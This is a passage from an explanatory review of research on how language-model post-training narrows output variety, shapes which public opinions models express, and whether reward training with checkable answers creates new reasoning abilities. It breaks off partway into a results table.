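The penalty prevents this extreme result but adds the starting model's bias. In another example from Xiao and colleagues, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, while a model's split is 90% to 10%. The formula gives almost exactly this split if the starting model outputs "apples" 80% of the time and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying the model's odds of 4 to 1 by the raters' odds of 7 to 3 gives 28 to 3, or about 90% to 10%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model would output "oranges" about once in 19,000 answers. Even a very large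 $\beta$ would leave the shares near 80% and 20%, so no value of $\beta$ recovers the raters' 70% and 30%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority preference practically disappears, preference collapse.

Matching the raters' shares makes sense for taste in fruit, and arguably for opinions, but not for questions of fact. To match these shares, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely. The optimum then becomes $p^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, which doesn't depend on the starting model. In practice they had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language. A measure of the mismatch between model and reward fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model, but much of the mismatch remained.

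*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and that the KL penalty resists it. This is the better description of collapse, since removing the penalty from the fruit example would leave only apples. But Xiao and colleagues are right that the penalty passes on the starting model's bias, and that a perfect reward model wouldn't correct that bias.

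GX-Chen and colleagues show that when several answers have exactly the same score, the objective doesn't change their relative probabilities at any $\beta$, so shares of 55%, 30% and 15% among them would stay the same. They still count this as a failure if a good answer remains rare, because they want every high-scoring answer to have a high probability. That is a stricter standard than asking whether training has reduced variety, and many base models would fail it too.

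Their remedy raises the score of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough to make all answers above a quality threshold equally likely. They report that it improved quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. As with typicality bias, the reward depends on how common an answer was in the starting model, but this remedy gives rarer good answers a higher reward.

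### Where models lose variety

Preference training could narrow a model's output through these mechanisms, but other stages of post-training can narrow it too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output variety at each stage for Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

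Two versions of the model went through the same three stages with different data. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 38% | 34% |

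The Think version lost most of its variety before preference training. Its fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, which probably gave similar answers. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and recovered some of the lost variety when it was fine-tuned on examples from more sources. Preference training then reduced Instruct's variety by 23 points, compared with 4 for Think, which had little variety left.

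Language models judged some of the preference pairs, so this is evidence about DPO rather than about human raters. It also doesn't separate typicality bias from the other mechanisms. Karouzos and colleagues note that earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to different training stages. In one study, DPO caused the steepest drop in variety in narrative writing, while in another, supervised fine-tuning reduced variety in reasoning. The stage responsible evidently depends on the data and the task.

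Word choice is a misleading measure of this loss. On story prompts, the Think version told more similar stories in more varied language. A measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The sameness also extends across developers. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, as showing highly uniform output in post-trained models of many families and sizes.

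Karouzos and colleagues tested only one change at the time of use, which was to stop the Think model from writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell and almost no variety returned. They conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem on their own, but they didn't test asking for several answers at once, which recovered much of the variety in Tulu 3.

### Variety among good answers

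Some of the variety in a base model's answers consists of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. Suppose a base model gives 16 different answers, four of them good, and a post-trained model gives eight, seven of them good. Overall variety has halved, but the user has more good answers to choose from. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality outputs.

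Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of variety comes from removing mistakes, using six tasks with answers that a program can check. They compared the loss among all answers with the loss among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following exact instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Removing mistakes therefore explains nearly all of the loss on the second set of programming problems but little of it on the instruction test.

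On grade-school mathematics, variety among correct answers did not rise with post-training. The base model got about half of its 16 attempts right, and these contained 1.7 distinct kinds of answer on a measure that counts near-duplicates as one. The post-trained models got far more attempts right, but with only 1.3 to 1.6 kinds among them. This hardly matters to a pupil who wants one correct solution, but it matters more to a developer who takes a vote among many attempts. Voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, although Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate because each model's attempts tended to repeat the same misconception.

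A program can't check stories in the same way, and the trade-off is sharper for them. Their variety fell from 6.9 kinds to about 2.6 on the same measure, but an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that later training leaves a model as mediocre as its training mix, though an AI judge may share the taste for familiar text. Preference training alone also can't be credited with the gain, because the models had been through all three stages.

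Developers who want both quality and variety can change which answers they reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods. One keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting the preference data, another gives unique answers more weight in training, and a third rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

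## Whose opinions a model expresses

Some questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, have no agreed right answer. A model's answer to them can't be judged by its accuracy, and "the majority" can only mean a majority of people. Anyone who says a model leans toward the majority has to specify which people, and what the model would have to do to represent them.

### Three ways to represent a divided public

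Suppose 60% of the public want a ban and 40% don't. A model could give the majority's view, match the spread of views by supporting the ban in 60% of its replies, or argue either side well when a user asks. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls matching the spread "distributional pluralism" and voicing a requested view "steerable pluralism". A model can do any one of the three and fail at the others.

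If 60% of the public supports a ban and a model supports it in 99% of its replies, the model matches the majority, but anyone who judged the public by those replies would think that only 1% opposed the ban. Researchers often measure this mismatch with the total variation distance, which for two possible answers is the difference between the model's share and the public's share, here 0.39. A model that chose between the two answers at random would have a distance of only 0.10, although its answers would contain no information about the public. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what people think. It also doesn't measure whether the model could write a good case against the ban.

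### Writers and populations

A model that imitated its training text perfectly would reproduce the views of the people who wrote it, and they may differ from any public. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argue that web text over-represents "hegemonic" views, roughly those of socially dominant groups. Their argument has four steps:

1. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in developed countries contribute more than their share.
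2. Some people find popular sites unwelcoming. In cases the paper cites, Twitter suspended people who had received death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up.
3. Web crawlers are less likely to find pages with few links, such as blogs where older people write about ageism.
4. Filters remove still more. The developers of one large collection dropped every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex, which also removed writing by LGBTQ people.

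They conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the American and British populations.

The evidence for the first step is good. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit. Filtering can still favour Reddit, since the DCLM classifier was trained partly on popular Reddit posts as examples of good text. The third step is weaker because it is inferred from how crawlers work, not from a count of what they missed. The largest gap in the argument is that knowing many of the writers are young men doesn't tell us their opinions.

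*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) directly examined the opinions in the public training data of open models. In every dataset, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. This is compatible with the claim that white supremacist text is over-represented, because racist pages could be a tiny share of the web and still be more common there than racists are in the population. Showing that either side is over-represented would also require a matching figure for the population.

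The same study found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the training data and the models' stances across eight policy issues. This suggests that models pick up the opinions in their training data, although eight issues is a small sample.

The views of powerful people aren't necessarily the most common ones. If a minority writes most of the text on a subject, a model that reproduces the text faithfully will express the minority's view most of the time. Its output would then reflect the majority view in its training text, but not the view of most of the public.

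### The survey comparisons of 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups, using

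$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $W$ is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and a model always answers "a fair amount", the similarity is 0.67. If the model always answers "not at all", it is 0.

All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. The base models were closest to people who were moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training doesn't always cause this shift. The table shows the similarity scores of two OpenAI models, one base model and one trained with human feedback.

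| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model was further from every group in the table, including liberals, although people often summarise this result as a move toward liberals. On most questions, including approval of Joe Biden, it gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers toward its most common one, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates well, so it reproduced the majority view of those groups but not the disagreement within them.

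The favoured groups resemble the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project, very few of whom were over 65. This suggests that raters may have influenced the models' opinions, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI has not published who rated answers for the models they tested. The opinions of people over 65 also matched the base models poorly, so the raters can't be the whole explanation.

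In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison across countries. They asked a post-trained Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers still weren't most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

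One question is close to a real version of the 60/40 example. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans chose the economy, but the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. In Russia, 83% chose the economy, so the model's answer was the minority view there.

When asked how a Russian would answer, the model overall gave answers closer to those of Russians, but it sometimes overshot. It gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 0.5% to it being acceptable. Among Russians the figures were about 31% and 42%.

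Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. They studied only one company's model, so the two results may differ because of the training data.

### Are the models answering the question?

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may depend more on the question's layout than on its subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that they tended to favour particular positions and labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the answers, the models chose almost at random. The models then appeared to best represent whichever groups had answers split most evenly across the options.

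This is the same coin-toss problem, and it casts doubt on the finding that base models resemble moderate people on low incomes. It does not explain the results for text-davinci-003 well, because that model gave nearly all its probability to one answer per question. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they changed the order of the answers.

The order of the answers still affects models' responses. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing it moved a model's average response by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set-up, a model told to answer as a liberal averaged 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one, while the same model answering as a conservative averaged 0.44 and 0.27. The order therefore changed the average far more than the assigned politics did, though averages over many questions can hide opposite differences on individual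 ones.

### Newer models

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (*Emulate or Estimate?*, 2026) avoided the problem by letting models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and having another model sort the replies into the survey's categories. They used 59 Pew questions about economics and three pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. In a separate test, they showed the models the possible answers and asked what share of people would choose each one. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

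| Model | Base, interviews | Post-trained, interviews | Base, estimates | Post-trained, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Post-training made the spread of interview answers much worse, even though the researchers set the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. But two of the three post-trained models estimated the spread better than their base versions did, and Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the estimation test, did best with 0.14. A post-trained model can therefore have fairly good information about public opinion without reproducing it in its own answers. Similarly, with jokes and stories, asking for several answers with probabilities recovered variety that single requests didn't show.

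The base models' scores are less impressive than they look, because giving all four answers equal probability would have scored 0.27. But on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses on the answer scale, the base models did clearly better than equal probabilities would have.

The base models also preserved the pattern of which groups agree with which, though they shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled the differences, as though they were imitating stereotypes. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that outsiders can't run this comparison on leading commercial models because the companies that make them don't release the base versions.

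*SimBench* (2025), a larger set of tests of how well models simulate groups of people, found that post-training on instructions improved predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. This would be expected if post-training concentrates probability on a single answer. For example, a model that gives the majority view 99% of the time is almost exactly right when 98% of a public hold that view.

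A model doesn't necessarily represent the opinions of people in the country where it was developed. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at simulating Chinese views on foreign aid and individualism, but it failed to capture what Chinese people with low incomes or no college education thought about capitalism.

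### People vary more than models do

Opinions also affect replies to nonpolitical requests. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday prompts like this. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one balanced reply and two that expressed opposite values. They compared replies on two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasis on security to emphasis on self-expression.

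In every country, people's preferences were widely spread around a peak near the balanced position. The researchers then collected replies to the same prompts from 21 leading models. Nearly all the English replies fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that included only 41% of people's preferences. This is a high estimate, because it counts everyone who was at least as secular as the least secular model and at least as self-expressive as the least self-expressive one. However, the main analysis excluded every case in which a person chose the fourth reply, an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, so it may understate how many people are happy with what models already write.

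The public's preferences were close to balanced, so the models weren't reproducing a majority preference. The result is evidence of sameness in the models' answers, but not of a pull toward the majority of the public.

The sameness also limits what preference training can correct, because raters can't choose a reply they never see. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four replies from a model independently, only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking the model for four replies "that represent diverse values" in a single request raised these figures to 60% and 53%. This problem differs from typicality bias and from pooling raters who disagree, because it arises before raters choose.

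The researchers used the single-request method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. In their experiments, a model learned to follow different values much better from replies that one model produced this way than from replies drawn separately from 21 models.

### Losing the other side

A model that expresses a narrow range of opinions by default could still serve everyone if it could express other views on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether post-training damages this ability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

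They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of one value, then tested them on new questions. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it chose the matching answer both when instructed to favour one side and when instructed to favour the other. The table gives the results for Llama with supervised fine-tuning, averaged over 12 runs.

| | Before training | After training | After recognition training |
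|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After training, the model chose the trained side in multiple-choice questions almost every time, even when the prompt told it to choose the other. Prompting still worked to some extent when the model answered in its own words. On a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested view, its answers for the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The multiple-choice result exaggerates how much of its ability to express the untrained side the model lost, probably because the training also used multiple-choice questions.

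The last column shows a partial remedy. Dierking and colleagues trained the model further on questions that asked only which answer fitted a given view, after which it could be steered again and mostly kept its default. They do not claim that the failure to recognise views had caused the problem, because the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions and may simply have given the model practice at being steered.

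A second experiment supports their caution. It used political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. After one-sided training, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

The researchers also varied how much the raters agreed. Under the strongest reward training, the model chose the favoured side 92% of the time when the preference data was unanimous and 93% when a quarter of it favoured the other side, so a minority of that size had practically no effect on the model's default. With a 55/45 split, the model chose the favoured side 70% of the time.

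To prevent this, Dierking and colleagues let the developer set a target share for each view. If ordinary reward training would give view $s$ a share $p(s)$ and the target is $q(s)$, the best compromise is

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) \propto p(s)^{1-a}\,q(s)^{a},$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty for missing the target. Suppose training would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 60/40. With $a = 0.5$ the split becomes about 92/8, and with $a = 0.9$ about 70/30. Within each view, the method leaves the relative probabilities of different replies as they were. It worked in two preliminary tests, but someone still has to choose the target.

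These experiments push a model toward one side of a single value, which is much cruder than commercial post-training. They show that narrowing can damage steerability, but they don't measure how much steerability current chatbots have lost.

### When a narrow default is reasonable

Failing to match a population's opinions isn't always a defect. Santurkar and colleagues call their survey a probe rather than a benchmark, because a model that matched the public perfectly would also repeat its prejudices. Matching can also make advice arbitrary for individual users. If a model supported the car ban in 60% of its replies, two people who asked the same question could get opposite advice by chance.

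Developers want a model to stay neutral on some contested questions or decline to answer them, but a comparison with survey results counts that as an error. When asked about sex outside marriage with no country mentioned, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave a 67% probability to "depends on the situation". In its written reply, the model added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgements. This is far from American opinion, but a developer might consider it the best answer.

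Another neutral option is to set out the range of reasonable views in one reply, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls Overton pluralism. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, so the question of whose opinions count remains. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking that a model's list is broad and that people hold the views on it, and notes that the result depends on who proposed and judged the views.

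The defence justifies neutrality, but text-davinci-003 wasn't neutral when it assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, and the models in that study declined to answer as little as 1% to 2% of the time. The defence also applies only when a model has no information about the user. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat or dairy by default, which is fine as long as it stops when a user mentions being vegan.

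## Rewards that check whether an answer is correct

A checkable reward depends only on whether an answer is right, not on whether a rater would like it or how many people would have given it. Developers can use one for most textbook problems, which have answer keys, and for computer programs, which can be tested, but not for opinions. Training with this reward can move a model toward the right answer even if most people get the problem wrong, provided the model sometimes produces that answer.

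### From attempts to probabilities

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) describes a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. With eight attempts it works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. A program scores each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
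3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
4. It raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive result and lowers it for those with a negative result.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

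To see where popularity comes in, suppose a model can solve a kind of problem by several methods. It uses method $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the method gives the right answer a share $r_i$ of the time. The model's overall accuracy is then $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$. In the simplest version of this training, each update changes the model's internal score for method $i$ in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

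The number of writers who used a method doesn't affect $r_i$, but it does affect $p_i$, because a base model uses a method about as often as its sources did. Suppose 98% of writers use a method that is right 10% of the time, and 2% use one that is right 90% of the time. Then $J$ is 11.6%, so training makes the rare method more likely and the common one less likely. If only 2 writers in 100,000 used the better method, it would be just as accurate, but the update would be about a thousand times smaller. With eight attempts per problem, the model would try that method on only about one problem in 6,000.

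### One attempt or many

Researchers mainly measure the result with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k, the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Training can raise one measure and lower the other. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test. After training, it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest.

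| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is eight times as good for a user who asks once, but someone who could check 128 answers would do better with the base model.

### Which style wins

Most base models have secret or poorly documented training data, so it is hard to tell which parts of that data reward training drew on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. Their training data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of problems and solutions, each in a recognisable style. TinyGSM has solutions written as short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on grade-school mathematics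 problems with a reward for correct answers, and tracked which style the models used.

One model with 150 million parameters was trained on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. Before reward training, it wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. During reward training, it switched almost entirely to the rarer but more accurate TinyGSM style within one pass through the problems. Reward training can therefore nearly eliminate a model's most common style if another style is more accurate.

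When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style instead, even though it started with a similar split between the two styles and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. Its overall accuracy fell, and it finished worse than the first model. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of the training. In most of their runs, the model converged on the more accurate style.

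A larger model, with a billion parameters, was trained on all three sets. At the start of reward training, it used ordinary language least often, and its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate, but the training shifted it toward ordinary language. It still ended up more accurate than a 150-million-parameter model trained on the same mix, which had converged on the TinyGSM style.

The simple formula above holds each style's accuracy fixed, so it would have predicted that TinyGSM would win in all three cases. In training, a model's accuracy in a style also improves as it uses that style, so a style that starts out behind can overtake the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. That explanation doesn't fit the case with the doubled dataset, where the winning style led to a worse result. So neither a style's initial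 share nor its initial accuracy reliably predicts whether it will win.

The models also lost some variety as they converged on one style. In the 150-million-parameter model that had trained on all three sets, pass@1 rose but pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A KL penalty ten times as large preserved some solutions in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

The models also learned more than a format. After reward training on grade-school problems only, the billion-parameter model trained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test. Another language model classified most of the corrected mistakes as misreadings of the question or faulty algebra and logic, rather than arithmetic slips.

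Language models wrote the solutions in all three sets, so the differences in style only loosely represent differences between human writers. *Echo Chamber* found that a model ends up repeating one part of its training mix, but that part had sometimes been the least common one in its output.

### Chess puzzles

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, followed individual chess moves through training. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on games between people, then fine-tuned them on puzzles whose solutions first listed several possible continuations. Finally, they trained the models with a reward given only if the model found the best move at every step of a puzzle.

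A low temperature helped the ChessFormers by selecting the most common move, but it can't help with a puzzle whose best move few players would see. Rewarding the model for solving the puzzle can help in such cases. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to one wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reward training then made the right move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a good deal of probability.

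To see how typical this was, Shen and colleagues compared a 50-million-parameter model's move probabilities before and after reward training. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

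This is more than the sharpening that a lower temperature produces. Lowering the temperature raises every probability to the same power, so it never changes how the moves rank. The power that best fitted the trained model, 1.35, removed only 17% of the measured difference between the two sets of probabilities. Even with a separate power for each position, the typical reduction was about half.

However, the model may still be able to find a move with a probability below 5%. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, and a 99.5% chance in 128. Shen and colleagues also measured the change from the fine-tuned model, so their figures don't show how far reward training moved the model from its imitation of human games.

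Pass@1 on the puzzles kept rising with more reward training, while pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. The training also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain this pattern because it can cancel the benefit of newly promoted right moves.

Pretraining still mattered, although the models were not rewarded for playing like people. Models that had learned to predict human games better scored higher on puzzles after the same amount of reward training, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. A smaller experiment with a billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems showed the same pattern. Training on human games evidently helped the models find even moves that most of the players would have missed.

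### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training with checkable rewards makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce, but doesn't give it new reasoning abilities. They also argue that the training makes some solutions harder to find.

The researchers compared open models before and after training with rewards for correct answers, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, the trained models always did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model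 but eventually lost the lead.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base and trained models had each solved 25 of these, and the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24, compared with 23 for the trained model. They also found correct reasoning by the base model on five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't explain all of the base models' success. It also can't explain much of their success in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

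A separate count supports the same conclusion. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that earlier researchers gave models up to 1,024 attempts at problems from two mathematics tests, and just 0–1% of the problems could be solved only by the trained model.

Some researchers question whether these measurements are decisive. Wen and colleagues, cited in *Learning from Less* (2026), counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and concluded that reward training does expand reasoning ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* also cites reports that much longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

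Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, the usual argument that training on human output makes models mediocre fails on these tasks. That argument is about a model's typical answer, which pass@1 measures. A model that used to find a right solution once in 200 attempts and now finds it in most of them no longer behaves like its typical source. On their view, the model is limited to the best work its base version can produce in many attempts, which may be far better than the average.

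A few choices may also account for the difference between the base model and the trained one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which the base model wrote most of a solution, but researchers inserted the trained model's tokens at certain decision points. This recovered most of the trained model's accuracy. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps but often chose the wrong one at an important point.

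### Steps that the base model never learned

Researchers need to know what a model could do before reward training to show that the training created something new. Yue and colleagues couldn't see everything in their models' pretraining data, but in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task for which they knew all the pretraining data.

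The task uses rules for replacing strings of letters, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". A small model was pretrained on long sequences of single replacements. In reward training, it received a string and had to reduce it to one target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution with one replacement per step was too long to fit, so the model had to combine replacements. For example, it could use the two rules above to turn "bae" directly into "a". The pretraining data contained no such combined steps.

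On the two hardest sets, with 16 problems each, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reward training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step against the rules and found that the model had learned valid shortcuts and reused them on new problems. The shortcuts became more common than single replacements only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

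The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 32,768 attempts in total, which suggests that its average success rate on them was below about one in 10,000. This doesn't prove that it could never solve them. The audit of individual steps adds evidence about how the trained model solved the problems, which pass@k doesn't measure.

The experiment shows that training can build a new, shorter procedure out of familiar steps. Without the space limit, the base model might have solved some of these problems one replacement at a time, so the result is more modest than solving a problem that was beyond the model at any length.

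Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared this training with fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions. Fine-tuning helped more at first but then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, probably because it copies everything in a successful solution, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failed solutions. In the earlier example with two right solutions out of eight, suppose an invalid step appears in one right solution and four wrong ones. Its total is $1.73 - 4 \times 0.58 \approx -0.58$, so the step becomes less likely, whereas fine-tuning would have copied it.

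They then repeated the experiment with an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. The fine-tuned version solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the space limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. It also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that the training had never required, on seven of nine circuits.

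In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found no new strategies in a comparable experiment. They fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic problems with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One group of models learned only to work forwards, another only backwards, and a third learned both but chose between them at random.

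All three groups began with about 80% accuracy on short problems. After reward training on longer ones, the models with both strategies reached at least 95%. They did so because they had learned to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. Neither group discovered the missing strategy, although it would have raised their reward.

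These models trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in the string task took thousands. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see anything new. Their result still contradicts the idea that a model must reproduce the proportions in its examples. The examples used each strategy half the time on both kinds of problem, but the trained model matched the strategy to the problem.

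### Why a few successes matter

A model can't earn a reward for a new strategy until it tries that strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns least from problems just beyond its ability, because none of its attempts succeed.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how much initial success a model needs. Small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. They then had to carry out sequences of two to four operations that included both. Some models first received 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences. The table gives the results on new problems, and the figures after reward training are averages over three runs.

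| Model | Worked examples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
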